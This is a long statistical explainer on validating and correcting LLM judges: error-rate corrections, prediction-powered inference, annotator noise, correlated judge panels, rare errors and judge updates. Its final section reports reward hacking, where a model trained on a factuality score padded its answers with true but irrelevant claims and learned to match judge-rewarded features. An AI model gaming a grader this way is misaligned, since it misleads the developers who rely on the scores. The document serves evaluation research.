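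The same work compared eight judges on 11 tasks, including factual consistency. A judge chosen by its agreement with forced-choice labels could perform as much as 30% worse than one chosen using the fuller labels. However, the researchers simulated the fuller labels rather than collecting them from people. They assumed different rates at which people who chose one label would also have accepted the other. The best of the ordinary agreement measures did almost as well as the new method until that rate reached about 20% to 30%.

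Few people would accept two labels for an answer to a question such as who wrote *Frankenstein*, so forcing them to choose one should do little harm. Forced choices are riskier for longer answers full of rounded numbers and loose wording. Researchers who already have single labels for such answers don't have to relabel them all. In the simulations, collecting both single and fuller labels for 100 items worked almost as well as having the fuller labels for every item.

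## Can human labels be used to correct a judge's errors?

A few hundred human labels can remove most of the bias from the score a judge gives a model, but they can't identify which of the judge's verdicts on unlabelled answers are wrong. The correction can make a comparison between two models less accurate if the labels cover only one model's answers. When the judge is no better than the model it grades, using the judge can at most halve the number of human labels needed.

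### Working back from the pass rate

Sensitivity is the share of correct answers that a judge passes, and specificity is the share of wrong answers that it fails. Solving the earlier formula for a judge's score gives the share of answers that are really correct:

true rate = (pass rate + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1).

In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) apply it to model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*.

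The judge in the fire-safety study had a sensitivity of 0.85, a specificity of 0.968 and a pass rate of 62.1%. The formula gives (0.621 + 0.968 − 1)/(0.85 + 0.968 − 1) = 0.589/0.818 = 72%. This must equal the share that people called correct, because the sensitivity and specificity were calculated from the same answers. In practice, a developer estimates these two rates from a calibration set graded by both people and the judge, then uses them to correct the judge's pass rate on thousands of answers that only the judge has graded.

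The denominator of the correction is Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. A judge that passes everything has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0, so J is zero and no correction is possible.

The formula corrects the total but not the individual verdicts. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) instead uses human labels to adjust the judge's confidence in each verdict. The method finds groups of comparisons in which that confidence is systematically too high or too low, such as those where one answer is much longer, and shifts it to match the human choices. On five benchmarks, this reduced the biases and made the judge's choices more accurate. The labels were preferences, though, so the result doesn't show that the method would work for correctness.

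### How uncertain is a corrected score?

If the legal judge graded 1,000 answers, the usual 95% interval around its pass rate would be 62.1% plus or minus 3.0 points, which excludes the true 72%. Grading more answers would narrow the interval without correcting the error.

An honest interval also has to include the uncertainty in sensitivity and specificity. Write θ for the true rate and *p* for the pass rate on *n* answers. Let *s* be the sensitivity, measured on *m*₁ correct answers, and *c* the specificity, measured on *m*₀ wrong ones. The variance of the corrected score is then approximately

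[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + θ²*s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₁ + (1 − θ)²*c*(1 − *c*)/*m*₀]/(*s* + *c* − 1)²,

and the 95% margin is 1.96 times its square root. (Lee and colleagues add adjustments for small samples.) Letting the judge grade more answers shrinks only the first term. The other two shrink only with more human labels.

With 200 human-labelled calibration answers, 144 of them correct, the legal judge's corrected estimate would have a margin of error of 6.5 points if the judge graded 1,000 further answers and 5.4 points if it graded an unlimited number. The 200 human labels alone would give a margin of 6.2 points. The corrected estimate is unbiased, but the judge adds little information to the human labels.

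Lee and colleagues worked out when this correction works better than using the same human labels to evaluate the model's answers directly. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least 85% when half of the model's answers are correct, and at least 89% when 80% are. None of the seven judges they tested on human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers, was accurate enough. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, so the result depends on the task as well as the judge.

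### Prediction-powered inference

The formula uses the calibration labels only to measure the judge's error rates, but they also directly measure the model's accuracy on a small sample. Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses them in both ways. In its basic form, a developer takes the judge's pass rate on the large set and adds the average human grade minus the average judge grade on the labelled answers. The legal judge's pass rate on the labelled answers is 9.9 points lower than the humans', so the estimate is 62.1 + 9.9 = 72.0%.

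An improved version, PPI++, starts from the human labels:

estimate = human pass rate on the labelled answers + λ × (judge's pass rate on the other answers − judge's pass rate on the labelled answers).

Suppose people pass 75% of the 200 labelled answers, and the judge passes 64% of those but 62.1% of the rest. The labelled answers were probably slightly better than the rest, so the estimate should be lower than 75%. The reduction is the 1.9-point gap multiplied by λ, which is larger when the judge's grades track the human ones closely. For the legal judge, λ is about 0.7, so the estimate is 75 − 0.7 × 1.9 = 73.7%. For a useless judge, λ is close to zero, so the estimate stays close to the 75% from the human labels.

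The table gives the 95% margins for the legal judge with the same 200 human labels.

| Method | Judge grades 1,000 more answers | Judge grades unlimited answers |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±6.2 points | ±6.2 points |
| Error-rate formula | ±6.5 points | ±5.4 points |
| PPI++ | ±4.5 points | ±4.1 points |

PPI++ is the better choice here. With the best λ, its estimate is at least as precise as one from the human labels alone, although estimating λ from very few labels adds some error.

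The error-rate formula has one advantage over prediction-powered inference, which is that the share of correct answers can differ between the labelled answers and the rest. Prediction-powered inference assumes that the two groups are alike, including in that share. If the developer had built a calibration set with equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, the legal judge would have passed 44.1% of it, 5.9 points too few. Adding 5.9 points to the judge's 62.1% pass rate gives 68.0%, whereas the error-rate formula still gives the correct 72%. The simplest way to avoid the problem is to choose the labelled answers at random from those being scored.

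### One calibration set for two models

Reusing a judge's error rates saves the expense of labelling 200 answers for every new model, but it can make comparisons between models less accurate. Suppose a second legal system is also 72% correct but writes shorter answers. Most of the judge's false rejections were of answers more detailed than the official reply, so its sensitivity on the new system's answers might well be 0.95. It would then pass 0.95 × 0.72 + 0.032 × 0.28 = 69.3% of them. With the old sensitivity of 0.85, the formula returns (0.693 + 0.968 − 1)/0.818 = 81%. The two systems are equally good, but the correction widens the gap between their scores from 7 points to 9.

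Reusing the rates is valid only if the judge's errors depend on whether an answer is correct and not on which model wrote it. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, warns that relying on this assumption can reverse a comparison between models. Fiedler compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on two subjects from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark whose answer key gives the true difference. The table shows Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets. Negative figures mean Qwen is ahead.

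| Subject and judge | True lead | Raw grades | Formula, shared calibration | Formula, separate calibration | PPI++, separate calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 (−49 to −19) | −0.2 (−64 to +53) | +14.9 (+6 to +24) |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 (−34 to −12) | −6.6 (−64 to +35) | +13.7 (+4 to +22) |
| Mathematics, Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 (−16 to −3) | −3.7 (−18 to +8) | −0.9 (−8 to +6) |
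| Mathematics, Gemma 4 31B | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 (−11 to −1) | −0.8 (−9 to +7) | −0.8 (−8 to +6) |

In biology, Gemma was better, but the shared correction put Qwen well ahead, with an interval far from the true difference. Mistral Large's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's. The formula divides by J, so when J is small, a modest mismatch in the error rates causes a large error in the score. Separate calibration avoided the false certainty, but the formula's intervals were then too wide to be useful. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but exaggerated its lead.

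Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between the two, with intervals. A large difference is a good reason not to share calibration, but sharing can still fail when the difference is small. In mathematics, the intervals for the difference included zero, yet the shared correction put Qwen ahead when it wasn't. The check also requires labels for both models, which is much of the labelling that sharing was meant to avoid. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) offers a partial remedy, an estimator that lets the error rates vary between groups of answers.

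A judge that relies on its own knowledge can have systematically different error rates for different models. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, used GPT-4's answers to a multiple-choice benchmark as the answer key, and created imaginary models by correcting some of Claude Sonnet's mistakes. GPT-4 was right on 84% of the questions, but its grades badly distorted the ranking of the models. It marks a model wrong for correctly answering a question that GPT-4 itself got wrong, so its sensitivity (the share of correct answers it marks as correct) falls as models overtake it. Error rates measured on older models are therefore likely to be wrong for newer ones.

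### How many labels can a judge save?

Dorner and colleagues also proved that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, even the best unbiased correction gives an estimate no more precise than one from twice as many human labels, however many answers the judge grades. The theorem assumes that humans and the judge grade each answer as either right or wrong, that the human labels are correct, and that people label a random sample of the answers being scored. A slightly weaker version covers judges that give a continuous score.

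To see where the limit comes from, suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly and the judge's grades are also right 80% of the time. Passing every answer would be just as accurate, so the judge must fail as many correct answers as wrong ones. At best, it fails all the wrong answers, which are 20% of the total, and another 20% that are correct.

The judge's passes are then completely reliable, but half of the answers it fails are correct. Without the judge's grades, the variance of a right-or-wrong label is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. With them, only the 40% of answers that the judge failed are uncertain, so the average variance falls to 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10. One hundred human labels combined with the judge's grades therefore give the same precision as 0.16/0.10 × 100 = 160 human labels alone. This multiplier can get closer to two as the model becomes more accurate, but it always stays below two.

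The multiplier is at most 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the judge's grades and the true ones. The legal judge's ρ² is about 0.57, so its maximum is about 2.3. This is consistent with the theorem because the official replies gave the judge information that the model it was grading lacked. A judge can exceed the theorem's limit if it has reference answers or is much stronger than the model it grades. In Dorner and colleagues' experiments, savings above a factor of two were rare and occurred only when leading models judged substantially weaker ones.

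In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) had eight models judge one another's answers without reference answers. They then used the answer keys to calculate how many human labels each pairing would save under the error-rate formula. On MMLU-Pro, only 6 of 56 pairings saved any labels. The best was GPT-5.5 judging the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B, where each human label was equivalent to 1.45 labels without the judge. On MMMU-Pro, which includes images, none of the 56 pairings saved any labels.

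When Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers, 84% of its verdicts were right. GPT-5.5 answered 80.5% of the questions correctly, so marking every answer correct would have been almost as accurate. With the formula, using this judge would require four times as many human labels as using no judge. PPI++ would give such a judge little weight rather than let it make the estimate worse, so the fourfold increase is more a weakness of the formula than a reason not to use a judge.

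Choi and colleagues also calculated how much a human label would have to cost before using the judge saved money. For the six useful pairings, this break-even price ranged from $0.09 to $21.55.

Choosing which answers to label is an easier way to save labelling effort, and Dorner and colleagues' theorem doesn't rule it out. Choi and colleagues grouped GPT-5.5's answers by its stated confidence and sampled each group in proportion to its size. With 200 labels, the typical error was 2.46 points, compared with about 2.8 for a simple random sample, which would need roughly 50 more labels to do as well. The method helps even if the stated confidence is inaccurate, as long as right and wrong answers tend to fall into different groups.

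### When the human labels are wrong too

Every correction so far treats the human labels as correct, although rechecks often find errors in them. Suppose people pass 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. If 72% of a model's answers are correct, people will pass 0.9 × 0.72 + 0.1 × 0.28 = 67.6% of them. Even a perfectly executed correction will then converge on 67.6% instead of 72%, and adding more labels won't remove the error.

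Choi and colleagues apply the same formula to people. If an expert panel has established whether some answers are correct, a developer can measure the annotators' sensitivity and specificity on those answers and use them to correct the 67.6% figure to 72%. Uncertainty about the annotators' error rates widens the margin of error, and labelling more answers the panel hasn't checked doesn't reduce that uncertainty. Without expert-checked answers or repeated labels, the developer can't determine the true rate.

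Human errors distort the judge's apparent error rates as well as raw agreement. Correcting for this requires another assumption, that on answers of equal correctness the judge's mistakes are independent of the annotators'. In the *DeepFact* study, specialists and an AI fact-checker were both wrong on 16 of 143 test claims, and independent errors would have produced about 15, so the assumption may be reasonable. It is least likely to hold for errors that sound correct, because they mislead both people and models.

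Correcting labels can change which judge scores higher. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared two judges, JEV and GPT-6, on 240 answers. JEV scored 87.5% and GPT-6 scored 86.7%. After people replaced 28 of the labels, JEV scored 95.8% and GPT-6 scored 98.3%. All 28 changes turned a GPT-6 "error" into a correct verdict. This is less surprising given that the recheck covered a selected sample and the annotators belonged to the research team.

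Correcting a judge with human labels can only bring it closer to the panel that supplied them, and even reliable labels can represent the wrong people. Narayanan notes that either the experts' or the crowdworkers' ratings of the same summaries could have served as the standard in a correction for annotator noise.

### Can a judge replace one of the annotators?

An alternative to correcting the judge is to test whether it is good enough to replace an annotator. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) presents a yes-or-no test for this, which needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items.

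1. Set one annotator aside. For each item, calculate the share of the remaining annotators who gave the same label as the judge, and the share who gave the same label as the absent annotator.
2. Count how often the judge did at least as well as that annotator, and how often the annotator did at least as well as the judge. Ties count for both.
3. Test whether the judge's share is significantly higher than the annotator's share minus an allowance, ε. The allowance reflects the cost of human labour: 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.2 for experts.
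4. Repeat with each annotator set aside in turn, and adjust for having run several tests.
5. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the annotators.

Suppose that on 100 answers the judge matches the other annotators better than Ann does on 8, Ann matches them better on 12, and the two tie on 80. Counting ties for both, the judge's share is 88% and Ann's is 92%. The test allows the judge to fall short of Ann by 20 points if she is an expert and by 10 if she is a crowdworker. The judge's share is significantly above the 72% threshold for an expert (p = 0.0003) but not the 82% threshold for a crowdworker (p = 0.09). The allowance is a judgement about cost, so a report that a judge "passed" should state it.

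Calderon and colleagues tried six models from 2024 on ten datasets, and at least one model passed on each dataset except MT-Bench. MT-Bench had only about two annotators per comparison, so setting one aside left a single person to compare with, which gave the test little data.

The test rewards agreement with the human annotators. Calderon and colleagues prove that, when the labels are categories, the ideal judge under this test predicts the majority vote. A judge that spots an error all the annotators missed therefore scores lower for it. A judge that passes can still give biased scores and need the corrections above.

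### When annotators label different answers

The alternative annotator test requires the same people to label all the items, a requirement that crowdsourced datasets seldom meet. If strict annotators labelled some of the answers and lenient ones labelled others, an apparent difference between two judges may be a difference between the annotators they were compared with. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) found in *AltRA-Test* that 11 of their 20 datasets didn't meet the requirement, and developed a version of the test that doesn't require annotator identities.

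The test repeatedly draws a random sample of items and three human labels for each. It measures agreement among the labels with Krippendorff's alpha, then replaces one label per item with the judge's and recalculates alpha. The judge passes if alpha reliably falls by no more than a set margin, by default a tenth of the human disagreement (1 minus alpha). For example, if alpha is 0.60 for the human labels, disagreement is 0.40, and alpha with the judge included has to stay above 0.56.

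Across 18 models and 20 datasets, the judges passed the test in 71 of 201 pairings, and in 95 when each used its best prompt. In one image dataset with known answers, the test passed 8 of the 9 model-and-prompt combinations that were at least as accurate as people, and none of the 36 that were less accurate. People were 94% accurate on that dataset, so this is good evidence that the test picks out accurate judges when people are mostly right. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, a judge better than the annotators passed 88% of the time with 100 items and 98% with 200. But a judge that answers at random can pass when people barely agree, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where alpha is at least 0.2.

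Overlap can also mislead in the opposite way, when researchers use the same labels both to choose the items and to set the human standard. Suppose three people are each right 90% of the time, independently, and a study keeps only the items on which all three agree. The selection guarantees that they agree on 100% of those items, but an equally accurate fourth person or judge would match them only about 90% of the time. The judge would therefore appear about 10 points worse than people. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) proposes choosing the items with one group of raters and measuring agreement with another, or putting a held-out person in the judge's place to measure the gap the selection creates.

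### Panels of judges that make the same mistakes

Shared errors limit what a panel of judges can add. If *k* judges are equally accurate and the average correlation between their errors is *r*, averaging them reduces random error only as much as

*k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

independent judges would. At a correlation of 0.16, ten judges are worth about four. At 0.82, they are worth 1.2, and adding a thousand more would hardly help. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites a study whose title puts nine judges at two effective votes, which by this formula would take a correlation of about 0.44.

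The Dawid–Skene model, an old method for combining annotators' labels, can make the problem worse. The model, which *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) discusses, estimates the true labels and each annotator's error rates together, from only the pattern of agreement. Its standard form assumes independent errors, so if two judges are near-copies of each other, it treats their agreement as evidence that both are accurate and gives them more weight.

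A better rule gives less weight to judges whose errors overlap. If two of three equally accurate judges have errors correlated at 0.82 and the third's errors are independent of theirs, the most precise weighted average gives the first two 26% of the weight each and the third 48%. This calculation requires the correlation between the judges' errors, but without human labels a developer can see only the correlation between their outputs. Two independent judges that are each right 95% of the time will agree on 90.5% of answers because both are usually right, so discounting judges for agreeing would penalise accuracy.

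Human labels are therefore still necessary with a panel, but a random sample of them is enough to keep the final estimate valid. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) describes a method in which people check a random selection of answers as results come in. In simulations, its intervals remained valid when the correlation between the judges' errors rose from about 0.16 to 0.82, and when all the judges failed together on about 8% of the items. The random human checks make the intervals valid, so the quality of the judges affects only how many checks people have to make.

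## What do published validations leave untested?

A typical published validation tests one version of a judge on one set of answers in one language. It gives little idea of how the judge will perform on another model's answers, when errors are rare, or after the judge is updated. Correcting the judge's errors requires human labels from the conditions in which it will be used.

### Experts and bias tests in healthcare

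*A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) examined how 49 medical studies checked their LLM judges. Human experts took part in 36 of the studies, with a median of three experts. Probably fewer studies compared the judge with experts answer by answer, because in some of the 36, experts only wrote reference answers or looked over a sample of the judge's output. The review counts the other 13 studies as having no experts, but its list gives the number of experts as "not specified" for at least seven of them. Poor reporting is common outside medicine too. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) found that studies using people to evaluate long texts often don't make clear what was measured or who gave the judgements.

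Even with plenty of labels, three experts can't show much about how the result depends on the choice of experts. In the Thai bar examination study, one of three examiners read the contested points differently from the other two, so a different panel of three might have had the opposite majority.

Nearly three-quarters of the 49 studies reported no test for bias. Three tested whether the order of the answers mattered, two tested for self-preference and one tested for a preference for longer answers. The shortage of self-preference tests is more worrying than the shortage of order tests, because 27 studies relied entirely on OpenAI's GPT models as judges, while only seven used pairwise comparison. No study tested whether a judge's grades stayed the same over time.

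Li and colleagues argue that a judge and the model it grades may share gaps in medical knowledge that standard agreement figures can't reveal. This is true of agreement between models, but comparison with independent experts can reveal a shared error if the experts notice it. The shortage of expert comparisons is therefore a more basic problem than the shortage of bias tests.

The review also found no study that measured how errors build up when several judges work in sequence. If three judges each err independently on 15% of documents, 39% of documents (1 − 0.85³) will receive at least one wrong verdict, but a study that validated each judge separately would report only that each was 85% accurate.

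### What 300 labels can establish

Suppose people label 300 answers, 200 correct and 100 wrong, and the judge agrees with them on 279. Raw agreement is 93%, with a 95% margin of about 3 points. If seven of the 21 disagreements are wrong answers that the judge accepted, the false-acceptance rate is 7%. Its 95% interval is wider, from about 3% to 14%, because the estimate uses only the 100 wrong answers.

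The uncertainty grows as models improve. If only 20 of the 300 answers were wrong and the judge passed two of them, its actual false-acceptance rate could be from 1% to 32%. Even if the judge had caught all 20, the rate could be as high as 17%. A developer who mainly wants to know how many wrong answers a judge lets through should therefore add more wrong answers to the sample, then weight the results to match the usual mix of right and wrong answers.

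### Validation on one model's answers

Even a much larger sample doesn't test a judge on answers from models left out of the sample. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (Du, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces PhysAssistBench, which tests models on answering a physician's requests using a patient's records and a simulated patient. GPT-5.4-mini judged whether each answer met the items in a rubric. Eight trained annotators, who were AI researchers rather than physicians, scored 3,864 of the same items and agreed with the judge on 95.37%.

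The paper gives a margin of 0.66 points, which treats the items as independent. About 18 items come from each session, so the real margin is probably somewhat wider. The agreement is still impressive. The tested model met roughly 70% of the items, so a judge that passed every item would have agreed only about 70% of the time.

However, all 3,864 items came from answers by one model, GLM-5, while the benchmark ranks 14 models. GLM-5 came first in English with 69.4%, and four other models scored within two points of it. If the judge's errors on another model's answers were mostly false acceptances or mostly false rejections, that model's score could move by several points and change the ranking. Du and colleagues break the disagreements down by task, language and type of rubric item, but they don't separate false acceptances from false rejections, so even the judge's net error on GLM-5 is unknown.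 They say the check is evidence only about the sampled outputs.

Spreading the same labelling effort over all 14 models would have given 276 items for each. At 95% agreement, the margin of error for each model would be about 2.6 points, which is small enough to detect a judge that fails badly on one model but too large to distinguish between the leading models.

Salinas (2026) is more optimistic about transfer. Sixteen US law professors made 2,918 comparisons of answers to contract-law questions, and the study concluded that a model judge can reliably extend the evaluation to additional models. The professors recorded which answer they preferred, so the result may not carry over to factual correctness. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025), which discusses judges of search results, recommends checking agreement on individual labels as well as rankings, partly because a judge that ranks today's systems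 well may still hold back new ones.

### Models of similar ability

Developers often use judges to compare two versions of the same model, which is harder than ranking models that are far apart in quality. In *The Progress Illusion*, Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025) tested whether popular automatic evaluations still match human rankings from Chatbot Arena votes when models are close. For each evaluation, they calculated Kendall's tau over all pairs of models, then over only the pairs whose scores differed by less than a typical published improvement (2 points for most evaluations, 0.5 for MT-Bench).

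The percentages in the table convert tau into the approximate share of pairs in the same order as the human ranking.

| Evaluation | All pairs | Close pairs |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length | 0.87 (93%) | 0.20 (60%) |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 0.82 (91%) | 0.32 (66%) |
| Arena-Hard | 0.77 (89%) | 0.21 (60%) |
| MT-Bench | 0.79 (89%) | 0.35 (67%) |
| MixEval-Hard | 0.87 (93%) | 0.08 (54%) |

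Guessing would order 50% of pairs correctly. According to Xu and colleagues, more than 90% of recent papers on preference optimisation, which trains models on choices between answers, report only AlpacaEval results. Many of the improvements they report are about as small as the differences that AlpacaEval orders poorly.

Even a perfect judge would put some close pairs of models in the wrong order on AlpacaEval, because the choice of its 805 prompts alone gives a model's win rate a margin of error of roughly 3 points. The human ranking is also uncertain for models that are nearly equal. WildBench compares each model with three fixed opponents instead of one, and its combined score matched the human ranking better than the score from any single opponent. The better match may come from tripling the number of comparisons rather than from varying the opponents, since mixing opponents on AlpacaEval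 without adding comparisons brought no consistent improvement.

These human rankings record preference, and Xu's team deliberately left out tests with objectively correct answers. *Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries* (2025) reports a similar difficulty in distinguishing summaries of similar quality by their consistency with the source.

The same problem can arise with factual correctness. Suppose one model is right 74% of the time and another 72%, and the judge from the fire-safety study grades both. With its usual error rates, the judge would pass 63.7% and 62.1% of their answers, ranking them correctly. If it passed 82% of the better model's correct answers instead of the usual 85%, that model's score would fall to 61.5%, reversing the order. Measuring a 3-point difference in the share of correct answers passed, to within 3 points, would take about 1,100 human-labelled correct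 answers from each model.

### When errors are rare

Companies also use judges to find the few wrong answers among many correct ones. Suppose a judge flags 95% of wrong answers and 5% of correct ones. Among 100,000 answers of which 100 are wrong, it will flag 95 wrong answers and 4,995 correct ones. Only 95 of the 5,090 flagged answers, or 1.9%, will be wrong.

In general, if a share *w* of answers is wrong, the precision of the flags is

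0.95*w*/(0.95*w* + 0.05(1 − *w*)).

| Share of answers that are wrong | Judge's raw agreement | Agreement from passing everything | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | 90% | 68% |
| 1% | 95% | 99% | 16% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 99.9% | 1.9% |

A validation on a sample with many wrong answers would find the same error rates in every row, but the share of flags that are right would differ greatly between rows. For half of the flags to be right when one answer in 1,000 is wrong, the judge must wrongly flag fewer than one good answer in 1,000. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 good answers with no false flags, so a set of 300 labels is far too small.

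### MagicSchool's evaluators

MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools, ran into this problem. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes 21 model judges that look for different failures in the company's AI output. One checks factual accuracy, and a few others check for problems such as mathematical errors and unsupported claims. Most of the rest cover safety, tone and teaching quality.

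Over six months, the company's judges flagged 140,000 failures in 2.5 million evaluations. A second model failed to confirm 94% of these flags, though that doesn't prove they were wrong. The team got better evidence by reviewing flags on 2,482 artificial test cases. The original judges raised 4,002 flags on those cases, of which 24 were correct.

The team then relaxed the grading rules so that only clear and serious failures counted, chose a judge model for each type of failure, and ran many of the judges up to five times on each answer. An answer was flagged only if it failed every run. Flags fell to 88, of which 43 were correct, so precision rose from 0.6% to 49%.

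The improvement is too large to dismiss, but its exact size is uncertain. The team checked the original flags with fixed rules and human review, but checked all the later ones by hand. It also adjusted the judges on the same cases it used to measure the improvement, so precision may be lower on new cases.

For three of MagicSchool's judges, moving from one run to three reduced flags by only about 40%. If a judge flagged 5% of good answers purely at random, it would flag the same good answer three times in a row only about once in 8,000 answers. Most of the mistakes were therefore repeatable, which fits the team's view that changing the rules helped more than repetition.

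Fewer flags could also mean more missed errors. To check for this, the team put together 570 answers with obvious failures, and the final judges caught all of them. The team prompted models to produce most kinds of failure, and wrote answers by hand where commercial models refused or the failure concerned safety. But it dropped borderline cases and kept only answers on which several model judges agreed, so the test doesn't show how many ordinary errors the judges miss. The factual-accuracy judge went from flagging about 48 of the 2,482 test answers to flagging one. Without labels for the answers it passed, we can't tell whether it became more accurate or just too lenient.

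### Updates to the judge

MagicSchool's factual-accuracy judge also shows how quickly a validation can become out of date. When the vendor upgraded the underlying model, the pass rate fell from 97% to 11% in one day. The team investigated and found that the answers hadn't become worse. A smaller change would have been harder to notice and could easily have been mistaken for a real change in quality.

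Li and colleagues warn that companies often update their models without announcing it. They recommend rerunning a fixed set of cases with known answers and investigating any shift of more than 5% in the results. This takes little work because the human labels can be reused. If a new version changes 12 of 300 verdicts, researchers can use the existing labels to tell which changes are improvements. The labelled answers will also eventually become unrepresentative as the models being graded change.

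### Other languages

PhysAssistBench directly compares the same judge in two languages, which is rare. The judge agreed with the annotators on 96.1% of items in English and 94.7% in Chinese. That gap is barely statistically significant even if all items are treated as independent, so it may be due to chance. The result is also weak evidence about less widely used languages, because English and Chinese are both common in training data and the underlying clinical notes were in English throughout.

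Several other studies each validated judges in one language, such as Japanese or Korean, but their questions and labelling rules differ too much for a comparison between them to isolate the effect of language. Kranti and Vajjala tested three languages, but had human labels for only some of their data.

### Answers trained to pass the judge

Developers also use judges' scores to choose between answers or to train models. Both uses favour answers the judge scores highly, including wrong ones, so its error rate on ordinary answers is a poor guide to how often it will be wrong in these uses.

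Suppose a judge passes 95% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, and a developer keeps generating answers to each question until the judge passes one. On questions that the model gets right 20% of the time, the share of chosen answers that are correct will be

(0.2 × 0.95)/(0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.10) = 70%.

On questions that the model gets right only 2% of the time, 16% of the chosen answers will be correct. The judge has passed every chosen answer, so its score for the system is 100% in both cases. Asking the same judge to grade the answers again would mostly repeat its mistakes.

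Training can have a similar effect, since a model can learn to produce the features that a judge rewards. In Amatya and colleagues' biography study, a model trained on a factuality score filled its answers with true but irrelevant claims. Using a different judge may not solve the problem. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026) found that judges can agree because they favour the same surface features rather than because they recognise quality.

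Three of the 49 healthcare studies used judges in training. In one, the judge rated a model trained to give health information in Vietnamese as better in 89.5% of comparisons, but no human evaluators had checked the judge. Without human labels for the trained model's answers, that figure can't show whether the answers became more accurate or only more likely to win these comparisons.
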